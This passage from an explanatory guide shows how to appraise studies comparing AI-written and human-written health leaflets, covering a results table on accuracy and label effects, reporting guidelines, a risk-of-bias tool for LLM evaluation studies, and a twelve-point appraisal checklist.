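| Claims that match the reference standard | 96% | 90% | −6 points (−10 to −2) |
| Perceived quality, human label | 3.8 | 4.1 | +0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Perceived quality, AI label | 3.4 | 3.7 | +0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Label effect | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) |
| Guessers who said "AI" | 46% | 54% | +8 points (2 to 14) |

The AI leaflets contain an average of 2.5 false claims each, compared with 1 in the human ones, yet readers score them higher under either label. The AI label lowers the scores of both kinds by about the same amount. Readers who guessed the source did slightly better than chance, so attitudes to AI may have had a small influence on the source effect, but too few people recognised the texts for this to matter much. A hospital should correct the false claims in the AI leaflets before it considers how highly readers score them.

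The +0.3 is not a finding about accuracy. Without correct and incorrect versions of the same leaflets, the table can't show whether the AI label changed readers' ability to tell correct information from incorrect information (d').

### What reporting and risk-of-bias tools ask for

Medical researchers have reporting guidelines, which list what authors should write down, and risk-of-bias tools, which help readers judge whether a study's methods could have distorted its result. Two reporting guidelines date from 2025. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, covers studies of chatbots' health advice, and TRIPOD-LLM extends an older guideline on prediction models to language models in medicine. A study can need both kinds of tool, since authors may fully report that their raters knew who wrote every answer, and that knowledge could still have biased the ratings.

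In *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first risk-of-bias tool for studies in which people evaluate language models' answers. Assessors rate nine possible sources of bias as low, high or unclear risk. They look at where the questions and reference answers came from, whether anyone reworded the questions, how the researchers chose among several AI answers, whether the raters suited the task, and whether the researchers set their outcomes in advance. They also look for both a description of the blinding method and evidence that it worked.

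In a trial of the tool on 16 studies, pairs of assessors agreed on 86% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.70. They agreed much less on how researchers had selected the AI answers (69%, kappa 0.30). The tool has no item on whether the analysis treats texts as a sample, so a study of ten answers could badly overstate the source effect and still get a low-risk rating throughout.

Published studies could improve a lot. Ye and colleagues describe a review of 137 chatbot studies in which blinding, reference standards and the evaluation procedure were often poorly described or missing. Another review rated only 40 of 168 studies (24%) as having a low risk of bias, although it used a general scale that fits such studies poorly.

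### A checklist for judging a study

1. Does the accuracy figure come from checked claims or from readers' scores?
2. Who decided what was correct, and did they know who wrote each text?
3. How many texts did each source supply, and who chose them?
4. Were length and format similar?
5. Could raters recognise the source, and do the authors publish the guesses for AI and human texts separately?
6. Did the same texts appear under different labels, assigned at random?
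7. Did the labels appear on both correct and incorrect versions?
8. Does the analysis include everyone who received a label? Look for exclusions after the label appeared, and for groups with unequal dropout.
9. Does the analysis allow for differences between texts as well as raters, and for claims that come from the same document?
10. If the authors report no difference, how large a difference does their interval rule out?
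11. How many scales did raters fill in, and which one did the authors choose before they saw the data?
12. Which version of which model wrote the texts, when, and from what prompt? If the report doesn't say, nobody can repeat the study or tell which systems its result applies to.
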